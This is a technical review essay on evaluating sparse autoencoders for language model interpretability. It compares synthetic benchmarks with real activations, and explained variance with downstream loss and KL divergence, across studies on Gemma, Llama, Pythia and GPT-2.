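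Finding the right L0 for a real model is harder because nobody knows how many features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since directions that mix in the same features are more similar. On their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also where probing worked best. The average can be nearly flat above that point, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are too low.

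Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the right value is closer to 200, then in comparisons at an L0 of 50 or 64, SAEs may score higher partly because they mix correlated features.

However, a wrong L0 does not explain the results of Korznikov and colleagues. Their synthetic features fired independently, and the target L0 matched the true average. On real activations, they varied L0 from 80 to 320, a range that includes 200, and the frozen SAEs stayed competitive on probing and editing throughout.

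### Whether random features are a fair test

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and the features in their test were independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that an SAE design that fails on SynthSAEBench is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the benchmark's features are linear directions by construction, as SAEs assume.

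Both arguments omit ways that synthetic data can be harder than real data. The small test by Korznikov and colleagues has 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, so a feature typically has an overlap of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour. The average in SynthSAEBench is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate about the same overlap for a billion random features in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B. By that standard, the small test is far more crowded than a real model is likely to be, and crowding makes it harder to tell which features are active.

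Related features in a real network could also share a small subspace, which would increase overlap within each group and reduce it between groups. An SAE might then find the group easily but fail to separate the features within it. Neither test measures this kind of error separately.

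## Whether high-variance directions are the ones the network uses

Suppose the activations at some site have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 99 and 1, and the network's output equals the second coordinate. PCA with one direction keeps the first coordinate and explains 99% of the variance. The reconstruction sets the second coordinate to its mean for every input, so the output becomes constant. Keeping only the second coordinate would explain 1% of the variance and leave the output unchanged.

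Two reconstructions with the same explained variance can also affect the network differently. Adding an error of variance 1 to either coordinate gives an explained variance of 99%, but the error is harmless in the first coordinate and as large as the signal in the second. Explained variance cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the activations and their reconstructions, while the effect of an error depends on the later layers.

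### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the activations at one site with reconstructions of them, ran the later layers on these reconstructions, and compared the new predictions with the original ones.

The comparison can use the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It can also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q,

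KL = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

KL divergence is stricter than the loss. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 50% and two other tokens 40% and 10%. If the replacement swaps the last two probabilities, the loss stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

Researchers often report loss recovered, the same fraction that Wang and colleagues computed. Its baseline is the loss after ablation, which removes the activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its mean.

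The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 after ablation. Loss recovered is therefore (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 99%. This 99% is measured against an ablated model that predicts text about as poorly as uniform guessing among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which gives a loss of 12.45.

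The SAE raises the loss by 0.11, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 10%. If ablation had raised the loss only to 3.44, as it might for a site that contributes less, the SAE's 0.11 increase would give a loss recovered of 78%.

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses a score without an ablation baseline, 2 minus the ratio of the loss with the SAE to the original loss. It equals 1 if the loss is unchanged and 0 if it doubles. The Gemma SAE would get 0.96. An SAE that doubled Gemma's loss to 5.88 would get 0, but its loss recovered would still be 69%. However, dividing by the original loss makes it hard to compare models whose original losses differ. Reporting all three losses avoids both problems.

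### Higher explained variance with worse predictions

The same log includes a comparison of TopK SAEs on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in which explained variance and loss move in opposite directions. With eight active entries, the results were as follows.

| Model | Explained variance | Rise in loss | Squared error per token | Variance per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 80.7% | 66% | 43.7 | 226.7 |
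| Pythia-410M | 96.1% | 77% | 161.3 | 4,131 |

The squared error is almost four times as large in the bigger model, but the variance is 18 times as large, so the explained variance is higher. The logged participation ratio for this layer of Pythia-410M is 1.18, so the first principal direction must hold between 85% and 92% of the variance.

A small reconstruction error δ in an activation changes the loss by about gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The effect therefore depends on how δ lines up with g, which may point mostly along directions with little variance. Explained variance weights errors in all directions equally and divides by the total variance, which one direction can dominate.

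The pattern was the same at all six sparsity levels from 8 to 256 active entries, but the evidence that the loss rises more for bigger models is weak. Each setting had only one training run, and the confidence intervals for the two models overlap at eight active entries. These SAEs were also all trained on only 10 million tokens, even though the bigger model's SAE had twice as many entries to train. With 100 million tokens and 32 active entries, the loss instead rose more for the smaller model, by 10% for Pythia-70M compared with 8% for Pythia-410M.

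In a further run on Pythia-70M with eight active entries, training for 50 million tokens instead of 10 million halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%, but reduced unexplained variance by less than a third, from 19.3% to 13.7%. Explained variance alone would therefore understate the improvement in loss.

### Errors of equal size

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 compared replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction and replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as with the random vectors. For SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

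The gap varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random error, while others did far more. Replacing the activation at a single token still produced the gap, so it did not come from errors that build up over many tokens. It also did not come from the tendency of some SAEs to produce reconstructed vectors that are too short.

The experiment's random vectors are a lenient comparison because they spread error evenly over all 768 directions, including those that the network ignores. Suppose that GPT-2's predictions depend equally on 100 directions, and that activations and SAE errors vary only within 300 directions that include those 100. A random error has 100/768, or 13%, of its squared length in the directions that matter, and an SAE error has 33%. The KL divergence caused by a small error grows with the square of the error's length, so the SAE error's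 would be about 2.6 times as high. The experiment was widely read as a sign that SAE errors are pathological, but a ratio in the reported range could arise even if they were random within the space the activations occupy. Random errors with the same covariance as the SAE's errors would be a better control.

Later work has shown that SAE errors are systematic. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. The paper suggests that part of the predictable half consists of features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the SAE itself introduces some of the rest.

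The paper finds that the unpredictable half of the error accounts for a share of the rise in loss roughly proportional to its size. If introduced errors were the pathological ones, that share should be disproportionately large, so the unpredictable half alone is unlikely to explain the gap with random errors.

### Removing the leading directions

Removing a network's high-variance directions is one way to test whether it uses them. Deng, Jin and colleagues did this in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* while testing a modified SAE. They suspected that activations contain a low-rank component that is important to the model but active on nearly every input, which makes it a poor fit for a sparse dictionary.

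They therefore added a linear path beside the SAE. It compresses the activation to r numbers, maps them back to full width, and contributes the result to the reconstruction:

x̂ = (SAE output) + UVx,

where V has r rows and U has r columns. No sparsity rule applies to the r numbers. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, a path with r = 24 reduced the number of dense entries (those active on a large share of tokens) by up to 84%. The SAE's entries also became better at detecting concepts at the same sparsity, although the path uses 24 extra coefficients on every activation that a count of active SAE entries would miss.

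The learned component consists mostly of the top principal directions and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Removing this component multiplied the model's loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal directions, which span almost the same subspace, multiplied the loss by 2.8.

Missing information alone can't explain a 7.5-fold increase in loss. Uniform guessing gives Gemma a loss of 12.45, and a 7.5-fold increase exceeds this if the original loss is above 1.66. With Neuronpedia's figure of 2.94 for the original loss, the result would be 22. A model with a loss that high assigns high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that the removal produces activations unlike those the later layers normally receive.

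A slight tilt can have this effect when the variances are very unequal. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the activation is (100, 0). Removing the first principal direction gives (0, 0). If we instead remove a direction tilted three degrees from it, (0.9986, 0.0523), we subtract a component of 99.86 along that direction and are left with about (0.3, −5.2). The second coordinate is then five standard deviations from its mean, although the cosine similarity between the two removed directions is 0.9986.

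This could explain why removing nearly identical subspaces has such different effects, but there are other possible explanations. The learned component may include a direction that matters greatly but ranks just below the top 24 by variance. Or, if removal means subtracting UVx, the result need not be a projection, because U and V are separate matrices trained together with the SAE. Tilting the principal subspace at random by the same angle would help distinguish these explanations. If the loss again rose about 7.5 times, the extra damage would come from the tilt and would not be evidence about what the learned path had found.

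The factor of 2.8 does not have this problem. Since 24 directions are only about 1% of the width, it shows that the network depends heavily on its leading directions. That does not mean they are enough on their own. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, needed nearly all of its residual stream's directions to recover 99% of the loss.

Deng and colleagues also ablated the 787 sparse entries most closely aligned with the learned component, which multiplied the loss by 2.9. They then classified MMLU questions by topic. Removing the learned component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance, but ablating 2,048 sparse entries related to the topics barely changed it. They conclude that the sparse dictionary spreads this information redundantly over many entries.

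### Entries whose errors cancel

Removing a single SAE entry can do damage unrelated to the direction it helps reconstruct. In Delisle and Tan's models, one direction holds most of the variance, and SAEs usually reconstruct that direction with a few dozen entries that point only partly along it. The entries' components in other directions cancel when the entries are active together, so removing one leaves an error in those other directions.

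In the opening example, the variances are 99 and 1 and the output equals the second coordinate. An SAE could reconstruct the activation (10, 0) with two entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33. Removing the first entry leaves (5, −6.7). This moves the output by almost seven standard deviations, so the entry looks very important, even though the SAE used it to reconstruct the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output.

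Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by splitting the contribution of each of the 50 most important entries into a part along the first principal direction and a part at right angles to it. In four models, removing only the part at right angles caused 88–100% of the original rise in loss. The entries therefore seemed important mostly because removing them broke the cancellation. On average, 47 of the 50 entries had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start.

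The network does use the dominant direction, which is tied to attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention in many heads regardless of their content. This is why Delisle and Tan add the direction back to the reconstruction after training the SAE without it. In the models where the direction dominates, this method reduced the rise in loss from inserting the SAE by up to 44%.

### A readout of rank 64

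Lenses provide another view of which directions matter. A lens is a map that turns an activation from an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses that multiply the activation by a matrix I + BA, add an offset, and then apply the model's own final output step. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, and BA is a low-rank update like LoRA's. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones.

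On GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, they compared three ways of obtaining an update of rank 64 at the final layer:

- Training at rank 64 from the start gave a KL divergence within 7% of the full-rank lens.
- Training at full rank and then keeping the best rank-64 approximation of the update raised it by 54%.
- Projecting the full-rank update onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised it more than tenfold.

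The 7% difference is smaller than the variation between training runs of the full-rank lens, whose KL divergence ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. Averaged over the 12 layers, the low-rank lens was less accurate, with a KL divergence 10% higher than that of the full-rank lens. In the first layer, the two lenses agreed on the most likely token only 57% of the time.

Truncation does badly because the full-rank update is not close to low-rank. Truncating it to rank 64 keeps only 59% of the sum of squared entries. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-64 matrix has a smaller total squared error across the entries, but this is the wrong criterion, because errors in the lens matter only to the extent that they affect the predictions on activations the model produces.

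Suppose an update multiplies a coordinate with variance 1 by 3 and a coordinate with variance 100 by 2. The closest rank-1 matrix keeps the multiplier 3 and discards the 2, which gives a mean squared error of 2² × 100 = 400. Keeping the 2 and discarding the 3 gives an error of 3² × 1 = 9. Training finds this better solution because it uses real activations.

Only the update is low-rank, as with LoRA, so this doesn't show that GPT-2's predictions depend on only 64 directions. Also, a lens shows what someone can predict from an activation, but the later layers may not use that information.

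### Why activations alone cannot settle it

Two networks can have the same early layers and different later ones. In the opening example, one could output the first coordinate and the other the second. Their early-layer activations are identical, so any method that uses only these activations gives the same answer about which directions each network uses, and must be wrong about at least one of them.

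Critics of interpreting activations in isolation have given several reasons why a network might not use the high-variance directions in its activations. One is that activations inherit patterns from the data that the network may never use. For example, if all the inputs (x, y) lie on an intricate curve but the network treats x and y as unrelated, a sparse autoencoder may still use hundreds of dictionary entries to represent segments of the curve.

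A network's calculations also create structure in its activations that nothing later uses. Suppose a network approximates x² with ten hidden units and computes its output as w·a, where a is the vector of hidden activations. The output depends only on a's component along w. PCA or an SAE applied to a would return several directions, probably none of them w.

Sparsity can favour the wrong units of description too. If later layers use colour and shape separately, an SAE trained on red and blue squares and circles can still learn four entries such as "red square", because each input then activates one entry instead of two. This example only holds when few colours and shapes are active at once. With k of each, the combined dictionary needs k² active entries and the separate one needs 2k, so the separate features are sparser when k is three or more. In either case, the sparser description may not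 be the one the network uses.

Gradients supply some of the missing information. In the network that approximates x², the gradient of the output with respect to a is w for every input, so a single gradient identifies the direction. Centring the gradients would remove this information because they are all the same. But gradients alone can mislead. If the hidden units have no offsets, all positive inputs give activations along one ray and all negative inputs along another. The activations then span only a plane, so any part of w outside that plane never affects the output, even though the gradient includes it.

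A measure of importance therefore needs both variance and sensitivity. For a small error δ,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of ggᵀ and g is the gradient of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. Multiplying the centred activations by the square root of the average F before applying PCA makes PCA favour directions that both vary and matter. In the opening example, this sets the first coordinate to zero, so the first principal direction becomes the second coordinate.

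The same calculation shows why variance is still a reasonable first guess at which directions the network uses. If the network used both coordinates separately, discarding one would add a mean squared error to the output equal to its variance times its squared weight. With variances of 99 and 1, discarding the first coordinate would add about as much error as discarding the second, even if the first coordinate's weight were only a tenth of the second's.

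*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses attribution patching to estimate how much each SAE entry affects the output. This method multiplies a change in activation by a gradient instead of running the model again for every entry. On 1,000 entries, the estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the effects measured by actual replacement, and above 0.95 for the top 5% by effect.

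Counting the important entries is harder because the count depends on a threshold. The paper sets the threshold at the 98th percentile for an SAE with 16,384 entries on Gemma-2-2B, then keeps it fixed for SAEs with up to about a million entries. The number of entries above it grows more slowly than the dictionary. The paper also reports 328 such entries for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A 98th-percentile threshold leaves 2% of entries above it, and 2% of 16,384 is 328, so the counts would have to match if the threshold was set separately for each model.

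Some researchers reply that activations are a good place to start because they contain all the information that later layers use from that site. Interventions, they say, can then filter out features the network does not use. They add that a description in terms of red squares and blue circles would be valuable even if the network used colour and shape separately. The critics answer that nobody knows in advance how editing a feature should change the output, so an intervention cannot easily distinguish a direction the network uses from one close to it. They accept that their examples are not proof and that activation-based methods may be a useful step.

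An SAE trained on the activations of several layers together would still split the intricate curve into segments if the layers only rotated it. Dictionaries trained with gradients address the problem more directly, but one researcher who tried to make gradient-based attributions sparse in a related project on weights found the training brittle and sensitive to its settings.

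## When synthetic models match real activations and when they do not

Researchers use synthetic data in two ways. Some generate vectors from a formula, such as a sparse sum of random directions, and use them in place of a network's activations. This lets them test how PCA or an SAE handles a known structure, but the vectors contain only what the formula puts there. Others generate sequences, train a real network on them, and measure its activations. Because the network develops these activations during training, researchers can use them to study what training does with known structure in the data.

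### Five hidden processes in ten dimensions

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five random processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols has its own token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The network receives only the token's number, with no indication that the token combines five symbols.

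To predict the next token, the network has to estimate the hidden state of each process from the tokens so far. The estimate for one process is a vector of three numbers with a fixed total, so it varies in two dimensions. The network could store the five estimates separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, which Shai and colleagues call a factored representation. Alternatively, it could store one number for every combination of states. This joint representation has 3⁵ = 243 numbers with a fixed total, so it varies in 242 dimensions.

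Suppose one hidden switch is on with probability p and another, independent switch is on with probability q. The factored representation stores p and q. The joint representation stores the probabilities of the four combinations, pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), which vary in three dimensions because they add up to 1. Both representations contain the same information, and the joint points lie on a curved surface that p and q fully describe, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 in both cases. PCA, which measures linear dimension, finds two dimensions in the factored representation and three in the joint one.

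In a trained network with 120 coordinates, 11 principal directions explained 95% of the variance in the last layer. The factored representation should need 10 directions and the joint one 135. The joint representation could not fit in this network, but networks with 480 coordinates, which had ample room for it, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time to find its directions. The five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when taken together, so their subspaces were close to perpendicular but overlapped slightly. Even the token embeddings had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number needed to describe each process's symbols separately, with two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

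The result held when each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it. The network can still update its estimate for each process separately, as long as the token reveals all five symbols.

The prediction fails when tokens are unreliable. Suppose each of the two switches is on half the time and tokens report both positions, but a faulty channel replaces half of the tokens with random ones. After a token reports that both switches are on, the probability that both are on is 5/8. Each switch has a 3/4 probability of being on, and multiplying the two probabilities gives only 9/16. Separate estimates lose information because a token's reports about the two switches are either both reliable or both random.

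When Shai and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the tokens at random, the spectrum hardly changed. With 10% or more replaced, the trained networks used more dimensions, although in every run the number first dropped to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, matched the prediction only partly. One with 32 coordinates needed about 10 directions to capture 95% of the variance, but one with 64 needed about 16.

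Shai and colleagues interpret the early drop as a built-in bias towards factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. Part of the drop has a simpler explanation in the output layer. If the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five symbols, so the logits vary in at most 12 dimensions. The network computes the logits linearly from the normalised last activation, so that activation needs few dimensions whether or not the network has this bias. With noise, the log-probabilities no longer add in this way, and the logits need more dimensions. The early drop could then occur because estimating each process separately is the quickest way to reduce the loss. This would not by itself explain why the embeddings factor too.

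Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that large language models also factor their activations, but measuring the dimension of those activations can't confirm this, because the theory predicts a dimension only when the factors are known. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has an effective rank of about 3,600, which is consistent with 1,800 two-dimensional factors but also with no factors at all.

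### Low rank and performance in 2018

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, used a training penalty to control the rank of a network's activations. Lowering the rank did not improve performance, even when a small number of independent factors generated the data, where a benefit would seem natural. Making the activations sparser did not help either.

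The covariance of a layer's activations can change without changing what the network computes. At a layer with no nonlinearity, we can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights. For example, two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 99 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.02. Rescaling them to equal variance raises the ratio to 2, while the network's outputs stay the same. Of the covariance's properties, only its exact rank is sure to stay the same. Far fewer changes are possible at a layer whose units set negative values to zero, where the only ones that always preserve the outputs are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

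A synthetic model can therefore match the spectrum of real activations without matching anything about the computation behind them.

### Tests beyond the spectrum

The spectrum-matched Gaussian passes any test that depends only on the mean and covariance. A model of real activations should also match them in other respects:

- How fast the SAE's error falls as the dictionary grows at a fixed L0. In a sparse sum of 3,200 features, for example, extra entries should stop helping once the dictionary contains every feature.
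- The distribution of coefficients along a direction. A Gaussian gives a bell curve along every direction, while a sparse feature is absent from most inputs and strong in a few.
- Clusters, such as those formed by repeated tokens.
- Curved families of features, in which related concepts lie along a circle or some other curve.
- The network's response when a synthetic vector replaces a real activation.

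*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tests how well a linear function of an activation predicts its squared length, a result that depends on the feature coefficients. On real activations the prediction is almost perfect, as it would be if each activation were a sum of perpendicular features with fixed strengths. For example, if two such features have strengths 2 and 3 when active, the activation is (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3). Its squared length is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, which always equals twice the first coordinate plus three times the second.

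A Gaussian centred at zero fails this test because x and −x are equally likely and have the same length, so no linear function of x can predict the length. A Gaussian with a large mean passes. With 1,000 coordinates of variance 1 and a mean whose squared length is 10,000, a linear function predicts about 95% of the variation in squared length, because activations further in the direction of the mean are longer. The paper describes its result as reassuring for the view that activations are sums of features. The evidence would be stronger if the result also held after subtracting the mean.

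### The first comparison with a language model

Researchers noticed early on that toy data and real activations give different results. In 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated toy data from sparse sums of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Some directions appeared more often than others, and their appearances were correlated. An SAE with a penalty on the sum of its coefficients recovered the directions almost completely, even with up to eight times as many dictionary entries as directions.

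The best settings were easy to find because the true features were known. To prepare for real activations, the researchers looked for signs of good settings that do not require the answer, and found three that worked on the toy data:

1. Dead entries begin to appear when the dictionary is larger than the number of features or the penalty is too strong.
2. Over a range of good penalties, the reconstruction error stays nearly constant.
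3. Dictionaries of different sizes contain similar directions, because there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but only one way for it to be right.

They then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. In the layer they present as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no dead entries, the error showed no clear optimum, and dictionaries of different sizes often had quite different directions. However, the plots for both synthetic and real data showed where the penalty became too strong, and both had a faint band of settings at which dictionaries agreed more.

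The researchers listed many possible reasons for the differences. The real model might have far more features than any dictionary they tried, or its activations might contain noise. A feature might be a spread of directions rather than a single one. The SAEs might also have trained too briefly.

In a later comment, a co-author of the report said he strongly suspected that the language-model SAEs had not trained for long enough. If he is right, much of the mismatch came from the SAEs and is not evidence about the activations, because comparing synthetic and real data tests the SAE's training as well as the generator. He also regretted that the report had given a figure of over 100,000 features for a model with a width of 256, since many readers took it more seriously than its qualifications allowed.

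### Error that remains as the dictionary grows

An earlier scaling study found that as SAEs become larger and better trained, their error on real activations falls as a power law towards a constant above zero. If the activations were sparse sums of a fixed number of features, the error should keep falling until the dictionary contained them all.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits SAE error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows at a fixed L0, while the remainder stays roughly constant. In the other layers tested, the remainder also shrinks somewhat, although few SAEs were available there.

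The paper's explanation is that the error has three sources:

error = features not yet learned + a dense component + errors the SAE introduces.

The dense component is anything in the activation that no small set of directions can represent, such as noise. If it and the unlearned features occupy their own subspace, a linear function can recover both. The errors the SAE introduces depend on which entries it selects. That selection is nonlinear, so a linear function should mostly fail to recover them.

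To test whether this separation works, the researchers needed activations with known features. They used the reconstructions of an SAE on Gemma-2-9B, which are exact sparse sums of its dictionary entries, in four steps:

1. Treat the reconstructions as if they were activations.
2. Run them through the SAE again with some entries deleted, to imitate a smaller dictionary.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and to the SAE's output to imitate introduced errors.
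4. Estimate both amounts from the error and compare them with the noise added.

The estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts, and the error curves resembled the real ones. The method fails on sparse sums of random directions. For these, the combined explained variance of the reconstruction and the linear prediction should have stayed level, but it dipped as entries disappeared and then rose again.

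The match with the SAE's own directions does not show what the real error consists of, because the researchers chose Gaussian noise for both other components. A set of features that no small dictionary can represent might produce the same level curve.

Other experiments narrow the possibilities a little. A more powerful encoder, which searches for good coefficients separately for each activation, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. New SAEs trained on the two parts of the error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the remainder and 54% for the predictable part. The remainder is slightly harder for an SAE to represent, as we would expect if it contains fewer unlearned features. But a gap of five percentage points is weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

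### Days on a circle

Most generators give every feature its own random direction, so in a high-dimensional space almost all pairs of features are nearly perpendicular. Some real features are arranged differently. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that Mistral and Llama models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, they span two dimensions, and neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of about 0.62. If they are seven perpendicular directions, they span six dimensions after centring and are all equally far apart. An SAE with one entry per day reconstructs both arrangements perfectly, so both get the same score, and the order of the days appears only in the angles between the entries.

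If the points fill the whole circle, the SAE can reconstruct them in two ways. It can use four entries, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, which reconstruct every point exactly but usually need two active at once. Or it can activate only one entry per point, in which case four evenly spaced entries explain 82% of the variance, eight explain 95% and 24 explain 99.4%. Each extra entry on the circle improves the reconstruction slightly but can't be used for another feature.

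Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a problem. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n entries reduce the loss on one manifold to n^−β. An SAE with N entries then distributes them to minimize the overall loss.

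If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because the SAE gains more by refining common manifolds than by adding rare features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many entries find only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this slower growth. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed one entry each, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

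Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres in various dimensions. For some of these surfaces, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 entries, with β around 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

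The fixed thresholds of these SAEs probably explain the difference. Suppose an entry fires when its score exceeds 0.9. At distance 1 from the centre, it fires for points within 26 degrees of its direction. At distance 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires. Narrow tiles therefore work only at one distance. TopK compares scores within a single activation, so it would not have this problem, but the sphere experiments used only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

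Michaud and colleagues consider this their strongest argument that manifolds may be harmless in practice, because real features vary in strength and earlier work had observed such variation on the circles. Their check of real dictionaries also supports this view. Entries that tile a small manifold should be nearly parallel to their neighbours, but in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at most 10 to 100 entries had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with another. In the SAE they inspected, the neighbours of these entries were dead. Many more entries had near-copies in an image classifier, although duplication could also explain that.

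Their estimate of α is less convincing. They ranked the entries of two Gemma SAEs by firing frequency, which falls with rank i as i^−0.57 in one and i^−0.74 in the other, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, they define the exponent as −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative. If each entry stood for one feature, a negative α would favour the harmless case for any positive β. But tiling would distort the measured frequencies, so these don't show which case holds.

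### Moving GPT-2 towards synthetic activations

Interventions test whether a synthetic vector affects the network as a real activation would. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) started from a real activation in an early layer of GPT-2 and moved it in small steps towards a target. At each step, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position. This distance usually grows slowly at first and then jumps.

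They compared four kinds of target:

- another real activation;
- a random vector from a spectrum-matched Gaussian;
- a shuffled SAE code, in which each active entry of the original activation gives way to another that fires about equally often;
- a structured SAE code, which also preserves the similarity between each active entry and the strongest one.

The table gives the average distance moved when the jump occurred. The last column measures how much the distribution of jumps differs from the distribution for real targets, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate).

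| Target | Distance moved at the jump | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 |
| Spectrum-matched Gaussian | 26.2 | 0.45 |
| Shuffled SAE code | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Structured SAE code | 21.7 | 0.11 |

GPT-2 reacts later when an activation is moved toward a Gaussian vector than when it is moved toward a real activation, although both targets are about equally far from the starting point. The Gaussian therefore fails this test even though it matches the mean and covariance of real activations. The structured code comes closest to real activations, which suggests that the entries active together are related in ways that a random selection misses.

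The structured code succeeds partly because of how it is built. Its strongest entry has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the original's strongest entry, a value chosen to match the average similarity between two real activations. Structured targets are also closer to the starting point than shuffled ones. When Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance between start and target, the gap between structured and shuffled codes narrowed.

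A second experiment moved each kind of vector towards a random one. Real activations could be moved furthest before the last layer changed strongly. This stable region was narrower around both kinds of SAE code, though wider for the structured code than for the shuffled one. The structured code's rules were enough to make it a realistic target, but not a realistic starting point.

The choice of synthetic vector also affected a conclusion about SAEs. An experiment on GPT-2 found that SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, two follow-up studies found that the difference disappears when the random errors follow the direction between two randomly chosen activations.

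### Structure in untrained networks

An untrained network is another kind of synthetic model, with real text and a real architecture but no learned computation. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random networks could score about as well as SAEs on trained networks. They used several versions of each Pythia model. One had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, with or without the trained embeddings.

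Another control kept the trained weights but gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred. Each entry's score measured how well a language model could judge, from the entry's description, whether a text highlighted the right tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were near chance. The interpretable entries in random networks therefore seem to depend on a token always having the same vector.

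The residual stream helps preserve this pattern by carrying each token's embedding through every layer. Activations for the same token can therefore stay close together even if the blocks add random functions of their input. An SAE can then give each common token its own dictionary entry, and such entries are easy to describe. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 entries, far more than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-70M had about 33,000. This may be one reason random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones at the smaller size.

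Heap and colleagues still found a difference between the entries from trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increases with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it tends to be lower and does not increase in this way, so many entries at every depth respond to only one or a few tokens. An earlier study of chess-playing networks, where a useful concept such as a fork need not correspond to any rare token, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

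A synthetic model that reproduces the interpretability scores of real SAEs may therefore reproduce nothing more than the repetition of tokens in text.

### The same behaviour from different causes

Synthetic models reproduce some behaviors of real SAEs. SAEs trained on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data also learn more similar dictionary entries when L0 is low, and can reconstruct their inputs well without learning good features. The version of Michaud and colleagues' model without manifolds implies that larger SAEs add features in order of frequency, which is roughly what researchers at Anthropic observed in a large model.

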